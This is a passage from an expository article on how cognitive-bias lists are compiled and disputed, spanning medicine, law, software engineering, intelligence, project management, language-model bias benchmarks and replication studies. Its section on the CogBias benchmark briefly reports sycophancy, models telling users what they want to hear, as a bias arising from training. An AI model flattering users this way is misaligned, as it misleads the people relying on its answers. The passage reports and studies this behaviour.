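The full list of 221 contains some mistakes. The spacing effect appears twice. Implicit bias has its own entry and is also given as another name for unconscious bias. The "stereotyping subadditivity effect" looks like two neighbouring entries run together. "Frequency illusion" is given as another name for the framing effect, but it is actually the impression that a word one has just learned is suddenly everywhere. Authority bias and the halo effect are separate entries among the 221, but among the 39 they are two names for one bias.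 Some of these mistakes raise the total and others lower it, so they don't change it much.

A bigger problem is that many entries aren't biases by the usual definitions. "Logical fallacy" and "systematic bias" are general categories, and attribute substitution is a process that can produce biases. Prospect theory is a theory of how people choose between risky options, and loss aversion, which is part of that theory, has its own entry.

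The list also has both "availability bias" and "availability heuristic". Soprano and colleagues define the availability heuristic as overestimating the likelihood of events that are recent in memory. That definition describes the error rather than the process that leads to it, so it makes the separate entry for the bias redundant.

Berkson's paradox is a different kind of mistake, because it describes a pattern in data and not in anyone's judgment. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have diabetes, 1,000 have gallstones, and neither illness makes the other more likely. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only diabetes and 900 have only gallstones. The local hospital admits everybody with at least one of the two illnesses and nobody else:

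- Of the 1,000 patients with diabetes, 100 have gallstones, or 10 percent.
- Of the 900 patients without diabetes, all have gallstones, because otherwise they wouldn't be in the hospital.

In the hospital's records, diabetes seems to protect people from gallstones, although it makes no difference in the town as a whole. That pattern would exist even if nobody read the records. If most doctors who read them concluded that diabetes was protective, that would be a cognitive bias. The paradox itself is much closer to a statistical bias, because it comes from how the sample was selected.

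Childhood amnesia is the inability of most people to remember events from before the age of three or four. It is reliable, involuntary and apparently impossible to avoid, so it meets several of Pohl's criteria. But the memories are missing rather than distorted, and someone who can't remember their second birthday has made no judgment that could be compared with the truth. An adult who concluded that nothing interesting happened before they were four would be making an error, but psychologists use "childhood amnesia" to mean the missing memories, not that conclusion.

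The spacing effect would be a doubtful entry on the list even if it appeared only once. People remember material better when they spread their study over time instead of doing it all in one session. The testing effect, in which practising recall improves later memory, is doubtful for the same reason. Both are findings about what helps people learn, and neither involves a departure from a norm. A student may wrongly believe that cramming works better, but that belief is not part of the spacing effect.

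The Weber-Fechner law, by which a difference seems smaller when the quantities are larger, is a borderline case. Dimara and colleagues kept it on their list while admitting that it blurs the line between a cognitive bias and a perceptual illusion. They justified this with the example of a $50 upgrade, which seems cheap to someone buying a $20,000 car and expensive to someone buying a $300 phone. That does look like a bias, at least if the buyer agrees that $50 should matter equally in both cases.

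### Why lists keep growing

Many of the newer entries describe findings that are older than the concept of cognitive bias. Psychologists had been collecting facts about memory and social behaviour since the nineteenth century, and compilers later put them on lists of biases. Hermann Ebbinghaus described the spacing effect in 1885, Caroline Miles reported childhood amnesia in 1893, and Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, and none of them was studying departures from probability theory.

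The *Timeline of cognitive biases* gives nearly 40 of the 221 entries a date before 1972. Some of these dates are questionably early. The timeline traces declinism, the belief that things are getting worse, to Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire, and compassion fade to a remark about mass death that Stalin may never have made. Even so, a good part of the growth came from wider use of the term rather than new discoveries.

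The same effect can also get a new name in each field that studies it. When a shop sells two products and adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them, the product that beats it tends to become more popular. Marketing researchers usually call this the attraction effect, and Wikipedia calls it the decoy effect. Soprano and colleagues sometimes combined such duplicates. They put escalation of commitment, irrational escalation and the sunk cost fallacy into one entry, since all three describe sticking with a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it.

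They were less strict elsewhere. Present bias and hyperbolic discounting have separate entries, although Wikipedia gives them as names for the same preference for immediate rewards. Effort justification and the IKEA effect also have separate entries. Social psychologists in the 1950s used the first to explain why people value a group more after a hard initiation. Consumer researchers introduced the second in 2012 for the extra value people give to things they assemble themselves. The two may differ, but it would take experiments to show that, and researchers can introduce a new name without doing them.

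Naming an effect also has rewards, though it is hard to say how much they contribute to the list's growth. A name gives other researchers something to cite and the public something to look up, while someone who shows that two effects are the same has no new effect to take credit for. A name can also keep an effect as a separate entry when the list is reviewed, because Dimara and colleagues searched by name and counted similar biases separately if each had its own paper.

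Companies that advise on behaviour have a similar reason to add names. The Decision Lab now lists an "AI literacy gap", in which people feel confident using generative AI without understanding it well. This sounds like overconfidence about a new subject. It also lists "accountability diffusion in AI", which closely resembles the diffusion of responsibility that social psychologists described in the 1960s to explain why bystanders in a group often fail to help.

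Wikipedia's volunteers have less to gain, but their choices can reach many people. In the LessWrong discussion *new cognitive bias articles on wikipedia update*, one volunteer recalls being sent links to interesting articles that they had written themselves. They also added a quotation to the article on Kahneman and later saw it in almost every short biography of him, including a newspaper column.

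Entries sometimes disappear, including well-known ones. Only three of the thirteen biases from 1974 are among the 221 under their original names: insensitivity to sample size, illusion of validity and illusory correlation. A few others, such as base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy, appear under names that later writers preferred. Misconceptions of regression, the mistake made by the flight instructors, has no recognisable entry, although Fernandez had a card for it.

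## Lists made for medicine, law, software engineering and other fields

A list of 221 biases is not much use to a doctor or judge who wants to know which errors to watch for at work. Several professions have shorter lists of their own, which mix entries from psychology with errors that practitioners noticed in their colleagues. It has been harder to show that these biases change real diagnoses, verdicts and plans, because most experiments use written cases.

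### Medicine

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Halifax, Nova Scotia, compiled the best-known medical list. His article *The Importance of Cognitive Errors in Diagnosis and Strategies to Minimize Them* (2003) has 32 entries in alphabetical order. He chose them from the psychological literature and clinical experience, without a systematic search. He called them "cognitive dispositions to respond" because "bias" sounded like a criticism.

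Many entries, such as anchoring and hindsight bias, are familiar from psychology, while others describe situations in hospitals. In triage cueing, the department that first receives a patient influences the diagnosis. In diagnosis momentum, a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as colleagues pass it on. "Yin-yang out" is the belief that nothing is left to find in a patient whom many specialists have already examined.

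Some entries are opposites. Base-rate neglect, for example, is the opposite of "playing the odds", which means settling for a harmless diagnosis because it is more common. Suppose a doctor sends home a man with chest pain who turns out to have a torn aorta. A reviewer can say the doctor played the odds. If the doctor had instead ordered a scan for a torn aorta and found a strained muscle, the reviewer could have blamed base-rate neglect. Both errors may be real, but with both on the list, a reviewer can find a name for almost any wrong diagnosis.

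For *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2017), Laura Zwaan and colleagues gave 37 physicians eight case histories and a list of biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores for individual biases ranged from 0 to 0.044.

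Hindsight bias, one of Croskerry's 32 entries, therefore affects the search for the other biases, which casts doubt on reviews of known mistakes. For example, Mark Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that cognitive faults had contributed to 74 of them, but the reviewers knew that every case involved an error.

Experiments avoid this problem by comparing doctors who received different information. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Heather Krieger (2015) reviewed 213 studies of bias in medical decisions, of which 68 percent confirmed a bias or heuristic. But 77 percent used hypothetical cases, and only about a third studied medical staff instead of patients or other people. Gustavo Saposnik and colleagues (2016) limited their review to physicians and found 20 studies, which covered 19 biases and 6,810 participants. Only two examined patient outcomes.

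Some of the best evidence from real practice comes from hospital records. Dan Ly and colleagues (2023) studied 108,019 patients with heart failure who came to American veterans' hospitals short of breath. Both heart failure and a blood clot in the lung can cause breathlessness. For about 4 percent of the patients, the triage note listed heart failure as a reason for the visit. Doctors tested about 13 percent of patients overall for a clot, and the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower when the note mentioned heart failure.

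Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure turned out to have a clot within 30 days about as often as the others. The nurses might have mentioned heart failure mainly when it was the obvious explanation, which would have made fewer tests sensible, but then clots would probably have been less common in these patients. Anchoring on the note is therefore a plausible explanation for the fewer tests, though the study didn't assign the notes at random.

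### Law and forensic science

The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich chose five biases for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001): anchoring, framing, hindsight bias, base-rate neglect and egocentric bias. They picked effects that could matter in a courtroom, without trying to make a complete list, and gave written problems to 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference.

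In the anchoring problem, the judges decided how much to award a man who had lost the use of his legs after a truck hit him. Some also read that the defendant wanted the case dismissed because the damages did not reach $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The injuries were so serious that this request was absurd and gave no useful information about the right award. Even so, the judges who read about it awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among the other judges. In another part of the study, nearly 88 percent of the judges thought that at least half of their colleagues had more decisions overturned on appeal than they did.

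The judges seemed about as prone as other people to anchoring, hindsight and egocentric bias, but somewhat less prone to framing and base-rate neglect. The effect of hindsight also depended on the legal question. In a later study, the same researchers asked judges whether the police had good enough reason to search a suspect, and learning that the search had turned up evidence made little difference to their rulings. The awards and rulings were all hypothetical. Actual awards are difficult to study this way, since the same case isn't tried both with and without an anchor.

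Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, studies forensic examiners, the specialists who compare fingerprints, DNA and other traces. In *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making* (2020), he listed eight sources of bias, in three layers, instead of naming the biases. Three come from the case: the evidence, the reference material (such as a suspect's prints) and irrelevant context. Another three come from the examiner's working life: base rates in earlier cases, organisational pressure and training. The last two are personal factors and the general workings of the human mind. The arrangement is practical because a laboratory can keep irrelevant context, such as a suspect's confession, out of the file, but can't change how its examiners' minds work.

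Dror's best-known experiment, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006), tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints and believed they were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion.

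Comparing examiners' judgments with their own earlier ones shows that they are inconsistent, even if nobody knows whether the prints match. But the first study had only five examiners, and the suggestion was unusually strong. In a follow-up, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. Half of the 48 judgments came with a misleading detail, such as a suspect's confession, and four of those 24 changed. Two of the 24 judgments without such a detail also changed, so noise probably accounts for part of the inconsistency.

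### Software engineering

For *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), Mohanani, Salman and colleagues searched the literature and found 65 papers from 1990 to 2016 that dealt with 37 biases. They listed a bias if a suitable paper on software engineering had investigated or discussed it, so their list shows which biases researchers had studied, and these may not be the ones that cause problems most often. Anchoring appeared in 26 papers, confirmation bias in 23, overconfidence in 16 and availability in 15. Each of 21 other biases appeared in only one or two papers.

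Inconsistent names made the papers hard to find. A search of five databases for "software" and "cognitive bias" returned 826 results, of which only 40 were suitable. Another 25 papers turned up in reference lists and in the publication lists of the most active researchers, and 23 of those did not contain the phrase "cognitive bias".

Mohanani and colleagues sorted the biases into eight categories from information systems research, including memory biases, social biases and "stability biases", which keep people attached to what they already have. Two of the researchers sorted the biases separately and agreed only 55 percent of the time. The categories may overlap, and some biases, including representativeness, fit none of them.

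Mohanani and colleagues also complained about how researchers used the names. Some papers used "system justification" to mean status quo bias. One described a "Parkinson's Law effect" in which people put off a task until the day it is due, although Parkinson's Law is that work expands to fill the time available. Another study showed experts a diagram in which a parent could have no children. The experts overlooked the contradiction, and the study called this attentional bias, which is the effect of recurring thoughts on perception, without identifying the thoughts. Mohanani and colleagues suspected that anchoring, framing, status quo bias and several others might all be forms of preoccupation with one piece of information.

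Many of the effects these papers report would matter in practice. Testers tend to run tests that show a program working instead of tests that might break it, and some papers link this confirmation bias to more defects. People also gave less optimistic estimates when asked how much work a task required than when asked how much they could finish in a given number of hours. But 30 of the papers relied on experiments, mostly in laboratories, and Mohanani and colleagues found no replications or meta-analyses. The papers proposed remedies for only six of the biases and gave no strong evidence that any remedy worked.

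*Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a later study in which Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched ten developers at a start-up for an hour each and found biases in 70 percent of the actions that the developers had to undo, redo or discard. That percentage is meaningful only when compared with the figure for actions that the developers kept. Hindsight may also have affected the observers, as it did Zwaan's physicians, because an observer who sees a developer delete work has a reason to look for a bias behind it.

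### Intelligence analysis

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He picked findings from psychology that seemed relevant to intelligence work and grouped them by whether they affect how analysts weigh evidence, explain causes or estimate probabilities. A final chapter covers hindsight.

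Some of the listed biases are especially relevant to intelligence work. Analysts pay too little attention to missing evidence, which matters when the other side is hiding things. They also tend to see a foreign government's actions as parts of a central plan, when accident, confusion or rivalry between ministries might explain them better.

Heuer divided hindsight bias by who is looking back. Analysts overestimate how accurate their past judgments were. Policymakers underestimate how much they learned from intelligence reports. Investigators who review an intelligence failure think the event was easier to foresee than it was. The three groups can therefore sincerely disagree about how good the reports were.

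Heuer mostly relied on historical examples and on experiments with people who weren't intelligence officers. Later researchers studied intelligence officers directly, with mixed results. Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave gambles framed as gains or losses to 36 intelligence agents, who showed larger framing effects than college students did. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The probabilities were mostly accurate, and the analysts erred mainly by being too cautious, the opposite of the overconfidence that appears on most lists of biases.

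### Economics and management

The biases of 1974 were errors in judging probabilities and quantities. Economists added anomalies in choice, meaning behaviour that was hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational decisions. Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, in 1979. A year later, the economist Richard Thaler used the theory in *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* to explain why shoppers care about money they have already spent, and why owners want more for an object than they would have paid for it. He named the second pattern the endowment effect. From 1987 he wrote a regular journal column called "Anomalies".

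Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 and let the students trade. Trading should have moved the mugs to the 22 students who liked them most. About half of those students would already have had one, so roughly 11 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The owners typically wanted $5.25, about twice what the others would pay.

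The students had departed from an economic theory in which owning a mug should hardly change what it is worth to someone, but none of them had misjudged a fact. Once compilers accepted a theory of choice as a norm, they could add the endowment effect, the sunk cost effect and status quo bias to the list. Surveys of behavioural finance still distinguish errors about facts from departures from a theory of choice. For example, *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2024) separates biases of belief from biases of risk preference.

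Some of the evidence comes from real purchases. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) had a university theatre give discounts at random to some of the first 60 people who bought season tickets. Those who paid the full $15 saw an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, while those who paid $13 or $8 saw about 3.3. Everyone had already paid, so the price should not have affected how many plays they saw. The difference faded in the second half of the season.

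For large projects, Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on their planning, ranked the *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021). His order is:

1. strategic misrepresentation
2. optimism bias
3. uniqueness bias
4. planning fallacy
5. overconfidence
6. hindsight bias
7. availability bias
8. base-rate fallacy
9. anchoring
10. escalation of commitment

Flyvbjerg based the ranking on his judgment after decades of research on large projects, and he did not measure how much damage each bias does. Uniqueness bias is the belief that one's own project is unlike any other, which leads planners to ignore how similar projects turned out. Strategic misrepresentation, which he ranks first, means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. It isn't a cognitive bias, because the planner knows the real figures. Flyvbjerg includes it because he thinks behavioural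 scientists focus too much on faulty thinking and too little on politics.

Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl had examined 258 transport projects in 2002. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten, by an average of 28 percent. This is strong evidence that the estimates were too low, but either optimism or lying could explain why.

Selection could also explain part of the cost overruns. Mohanani and colleagues mention the winner's curse, in which a client picks the cheapest bid rather than the most realistic one. Suppose a project will cost 100 million, and five contractors make estimates that are right on average but vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 million. The lowest estimate will average about 88 million. A client who always accepts it will see costs overrun by about 13 percent on a typical project, even though no contractor is biased or dishonest.

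### Test sets for language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote, so researchers have tested whether the models show human biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues made the largest set of tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). They started with the 188 biases on John Manoogian's poster, counted how many management publications mentioned each one, and kept the 30 mentioned most often. They replaced five of these, three because no test seemed suitable and two because they looked like duplicates.

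They wrote a pair of templates for each bias. In the anchoring pair, a manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on something. In one version, the manager is first asked whether to spend more than a given figure, such as 87 percent. For each bias, they filled the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which gave 30,000 tests. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models they tested. Much better models have since replaced those, but the tests are still in use.

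#### CogBias and its fourth family

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) combined these tests with three other collections and sorted biases into four families with 11 categories. Each model got every problem twice, once with a possible trigger for a bias and once without. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which were already old by then.

| Family | Example | Result for the three models |
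|---|---|---|
| Judgment and decision | Anchoring | Answers shifted by an average of 3 to 8 points on a scale of 100 |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever product comes first | The order changed 30 to 66 percent of choices |
| Social and belief-related | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | 83 to 91 percent correct on questions without enough information |
| Response and interaction | Choosing the first answer to an opinion question | 77 to 79 percent chose it, compared with 37 percent by chance |

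Huang and colleagues say the fourth family lacks a direct human counterpart. It includes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), long-windedness and a preference for the first option. They grouped biases by cause and attribute only this family to the way companies train models. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer answers that are long or agree with them, the model will produce more of those, whether or not they are correct.

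The behaviour itself is similar to people's, though. People flatter each other, and survey researchers have long known that respondents tend to agree with statements and that the order of the options affects their choices. The questions for this family also come from a project that compared models with human survey respondents. The category is necessary if the list is arranged by cause, but a list arranged by behaviour could have put most of it next to the human versions.

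The tests also match the categories only loosely. The social family is supposed to cover confirmation bias and overconfidence, but its questions are about stereotypes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test confirmation bias or availability, although the 11 categories include both.

#### What counts as a biased answer

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 language models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. They left out effects that seemed to be special cases of others, had not replicated well, or had causes that could not apply to a model. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 percent.

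Such percentages need care, because some of their examples count a reasonable answer as a bias. In one, the model has to tell a therapist from an electrician when one of them is wearing overalls and boots and the other a shirt and dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in the shirt as representativeness bias, because either person is equally likely to be the therapist. That is true only if one ignores the clothes. Suppose electricians wear overalls half the time, therapists wear them one time in fifty, and both otherwise wear a shirt. Then the odds that the person in the shirt is the therapist are (0.98 × 0.5) to (0.02 × 0.5), or 49 to 1.

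In another example, a player can take 100 coins or a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues treat the safe choice as biased, calling it "prospect theory bias". But a cautious player who takes the 100 coins hasn't made a mistake. This bias and representativeness were among those the models showed most often, perhaps partly because some of the supposedly biased answers were reasonable.

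#### Newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of the tests by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models in October 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The score for each test was:

score = direction × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means the answers shifted the way people's answers would. If the average answer on an 11-point scale rises from 5 to 7, and people's answers would also have risen, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

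Anchoring scored 0.16 on average and was positive in every model. Framing scored −0.34, so the wording moved the models in the opposite direction from people. All seven models also tended toward the reverse of loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, but with only five tests per bias, chance could explain those results. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases.

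A reversed score isn't always an error. Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who maximises average winnings would score as the opposite of loss-averse on these tests. The five framing tests also use the same pair of templates, so the reversal could come from the templates' wording.

In November 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on new base-rate problems about what a positive test result means. Most people get this kind of problem wrong, but all the models came so close to the right answers that there was no base-rate neglect to study. Presentation still mattered for Qwen3-8B, a small, weaker model. It did well on these problems but missed by an average of 30 percentage points in a small pilot that put the figures into a story.

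GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the reverse of hindsight bias. When they reconstructed what they would have predicted after learning how a situation had turned out, they gave the actual outcome a slightly lower probability than before, whereas people usually give it a higher one.

Jhang's anchors, which the question described as output from a random number generator, had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Kraishan found a stronger anchoring effect, but the two tests used different kinds of questions as well as different models. Jhang asked about facts, and the best models often knew the answer. Kraishan's budget question has no correct answer, and someone who asks whether a manager will spend more than 87 percent may seem to be hinting at a sensible figure.

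Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, they argue that models amplify human bias and that the problem gets worse with each generation. Their claim is about what they call sociocognitive biases, so success on base-rate problems doesn't refute it. But that success does mean that "cognitive bias in language models" is too broad a category to improve or worsen as a whole.

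### The lists compared

Six of the lists are similar enough to compare directly. The table leaves out Dror's, which contains causes and not biases.

| Bias | Medicine (Croskerry) | Law (Guthrie) | Software (Mohanani) | Intelligence (Heuer) | Projects (Flyvbjerg) | Models (CogBias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Availability | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
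| Base-rate neglect | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hindsight bias | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Framing | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Overconfidence | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sunk cost or escalation | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Confirmation bias | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Only anchoring is on all six lists. This may be as much because it is easy to study as because it affects work in all these fields, since an anchoring experiment needs only a question and a number. The compilers also read the same psychologists, so they did not identify anchoring independently. A "no" can be misleading. Heuer has no entry for confirmation bias in his chapters on biases, but another chapter describes a method for testing rival explanations that he designed to counteract it.

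Most entries found on only one list are specific to one kind of work. Triage cueing occurs only where patients are triaged, and the tendency to see a central plan matters most to people who study foreign governments. Many of these entries might be familiar biases in a new setting. Triage cueing, for example, looks a lot like anchoring on the first opinion.

Anchoring means different things in different fields. In Guthrie's work on judges, it means the influence of a number. Croskerry uses the term for doctors who fix on a patient's first symptoms and don't revise their diagnosis later, and Mohanani and colleagues found software papers that used it for attachment to almost any early idea. Zhou and colleagues say a model shows anchoring if it rates the same financial news differently when they change the company's name. They test for framing by translating a question from Chinese into English.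 A reader who combined the anchoring results from these fields would be averaging several different effects.

Tversky and Kahneman criticised people for ignoring base rates, but Dror lists base rates as a source of bias. An examiner who has seen many matching fingerprints may expect the next pair to match as well, and Bayes' rule seems to support this. Whether the examiner should use the base rate depends on what the report is for. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 that a suspect left a print, and the prints are five times as likely to look this similar if the suspect did. The correct odds are 20 to 1. If the examiner has already included the other evidence and reports 20 to 1, a jury that takes this as the strength of the fingerprint evidence alone will multiply by 4 again and arrive at 80 to 1. An examiner whose report is only one part of the evidence should therefore leave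 the base rate to the court, while a doctor who makes the final diagnosis should use it.

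## Whether the listed biases replicate and whether they are distinct

Dimara and colleagues kept a bias on their list if they could find one suitable experiment. Psychologists now trust single experiments less. Since about 2010 they have repeated many well-known studies with larger samples and often failed to get the original result. Replications from across the social and behavioural sciences, published in April 2026, found a median effect, expressed as a correlation, of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Between 29 and 75 percent of the replications succeeded, depending on which of thirteen definitions of success is used.

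### The Many Labs projects

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs 1, repeated 13 short experiments with 6,344 people at 36 sites, 25 of them in the United States. Ten of the effects clearly replicated, including all four that appear on most lists of biases. Its sequel, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), tested 28 findings, each with roughly 7,000 people. Only 15 replicated, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

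Those last two figures are values of Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread of individual answers:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual answers

If d is 0.6, a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 66 percent of the time. If d is 0.04, that happens 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. In the table, the first four effects come from Many Labs 1 and the rest from Many Labs 2.

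| Effect | What the experiment compared | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates of four quantities after a low or a high number | 0.93 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Framing | Choices in the disease problem, worded as lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.6 |
| Retrospective gambler's fallacy | Guesses at how often a man had already rolled his dice, after he rolled three sixes or two sixes and a three | 0.69 | 0.6 |
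| Sunk cost | Willingness to attend a match in freezing weather with a paid or a free ticket | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Correspondence bias | Guesses at the real opinion of an essay writer who had to argue for or against the death penalty | 2.47 (Americans), 0.74 (Japanese) | 1.8 |
| Incidental anchoring | Sales forecasts for a phone called the P97 or the P17 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Affect and risk | Preference for a film star's kiss over $50, when the prize was certain or had a 1 percent chance | 0.74 | −0.08 |

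Anchoring looks like the strongest of the classic biases, but the anchors in the replication gave people real information, unlike the meaningless numbers in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The experimenters told people, for example, that Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet or lower than 45,500 feet. Both statements are true, and someone who knows little about mountains could reasonably take them as hints. The very large effects therefore combine anchoring with sensible use of information, and they don't show how much a meaningless number changes people's estimates.

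The phone experiment did use a meaningless number, and the effect almost vanished. People expected 49.9 percent of sales to come from their own region when the phone was called the P97, and 49.0 percent when it was called the P17. The original researchers had worried that the number keys on a computer keyboard might act as anchors, so 11 sites ran the study on paper, with no better result. Attempts to replicate anchoring with numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice have also failed. In the 1974 experiment, people had to compare the number with the quantity before they gave an estimate, so these failures don't count against it. But the lists have a single entry for "anchoring", which covers both effects that replicate and effects that don't.

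In Many Labs 1, the size of an effect depended mostly on which effect was being tested and hardly at all on where people took part. This is reassuring, given that the best-known pattern in the causes-of-death studies appeared in Oregon but not in Germany or Switzerland. However, most of the Many Labs 1 sites were in rich Western countries.

A successful replication can repeat the original study's weaknesses. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Commentaries and Rejoinder on Klein et al.*, objected that psychologists sample people carefully but often use a single story to represent a whole class of situations. If 36 laboratories had repeated the letter study with its original five letters, they might all have got the original result without learning that other letters can reverse the error.

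### The Hong Kong replications

Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, has organised the largest effort to repeat classic studies of judgment and decision-making. His students run most of the experiments on large online samples. In *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (2019), Feldman counted 23 successful replications, 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 likely failures as of May 2019.

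The team has since completed more than 120 replications. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on all 28 that the team had planned for 2019 and 2020, including some in social psychology. The original articles had a median of 1,039 citations. Sixteen of the replications, or 57 percent, succeeded, meaning they found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Researchers who bet on the results had expected 70 percent to succeed.

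With only 28 studies, the long-run success rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 75 percent. The failures are still informative, because each study had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. If all the original effect sizes had been right, about 27 of the 28 studies should have succeeded.

The early work on representativeness has replicated better. Lewend Mayiwar, Feldman and colleagues (2024) repeated nine experiments from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper *Subjective Probability* and got the original result in eight. The usual lists of biases don't show which entries have this kind of support. Volunteers at FORRT, an open-science organisation, are compiling a catalogue, *Replications & Reversals*, that records the results of retesting effects in social science.

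### Three disputed effects

#### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logic. The weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that writing grammatically takes the same skills as noticing bad grammar, so the least skilled cannot see how badly they are doing.

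Regression toward the mean could produce much the same pattern. Suppose everyone's estimate of their own percentile starts at 65, because most people think they are above average, and moves only 0.3 points for each point by which their true percentile differs from 50. The weakest quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, will put themselves at 65 − 0.3 × 37.5, or about 54. The best quarter, whose average is 87.5, will put themselves at about 76. The weakest students make by far the largest errors, although everyone has equally poor insight and equal optimism.

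Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) tested whether less able people have worse insight into their own ability by comparing 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. If so, the estimates should have been more scattered at the bottom of the scale, and the relationship between estimate and score should have been weaker there. Neither was clearly the case. Rachel Jansen and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion after repeating two of the original tests with much larger samples. Their results best fitted a model in which weaker performers were worse at telling whether they had answered a question correctly. The overestimation is easy to reproduce, but researchers dispute whether lack of skill causes it.

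#### Hungry judges

Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 parole rulings by Israeli judges. The share decided in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then jumped back to 65 percent after a meal break. Many writers have cited this as proof that tired or hungry people make harsher decisions.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and they won parole less often. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account.

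Andreas Glöckner (2016) suggested another cause. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge with a few minutes left before lunch might postpone a case that looks long and take a short one, which will usually end in a refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could account for part of the drop in favourable rulings. Hunger may still matter, but nobody can measure its effect from these records without knowing how the judges and staff arranged the cases.

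#### The size of loss aversion

Researchers usually measure loss aversion by a number called lambda. If lambda is 2, losing $100 matters as much as winning $200. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 in 1992, from a study of 25 graduate students.

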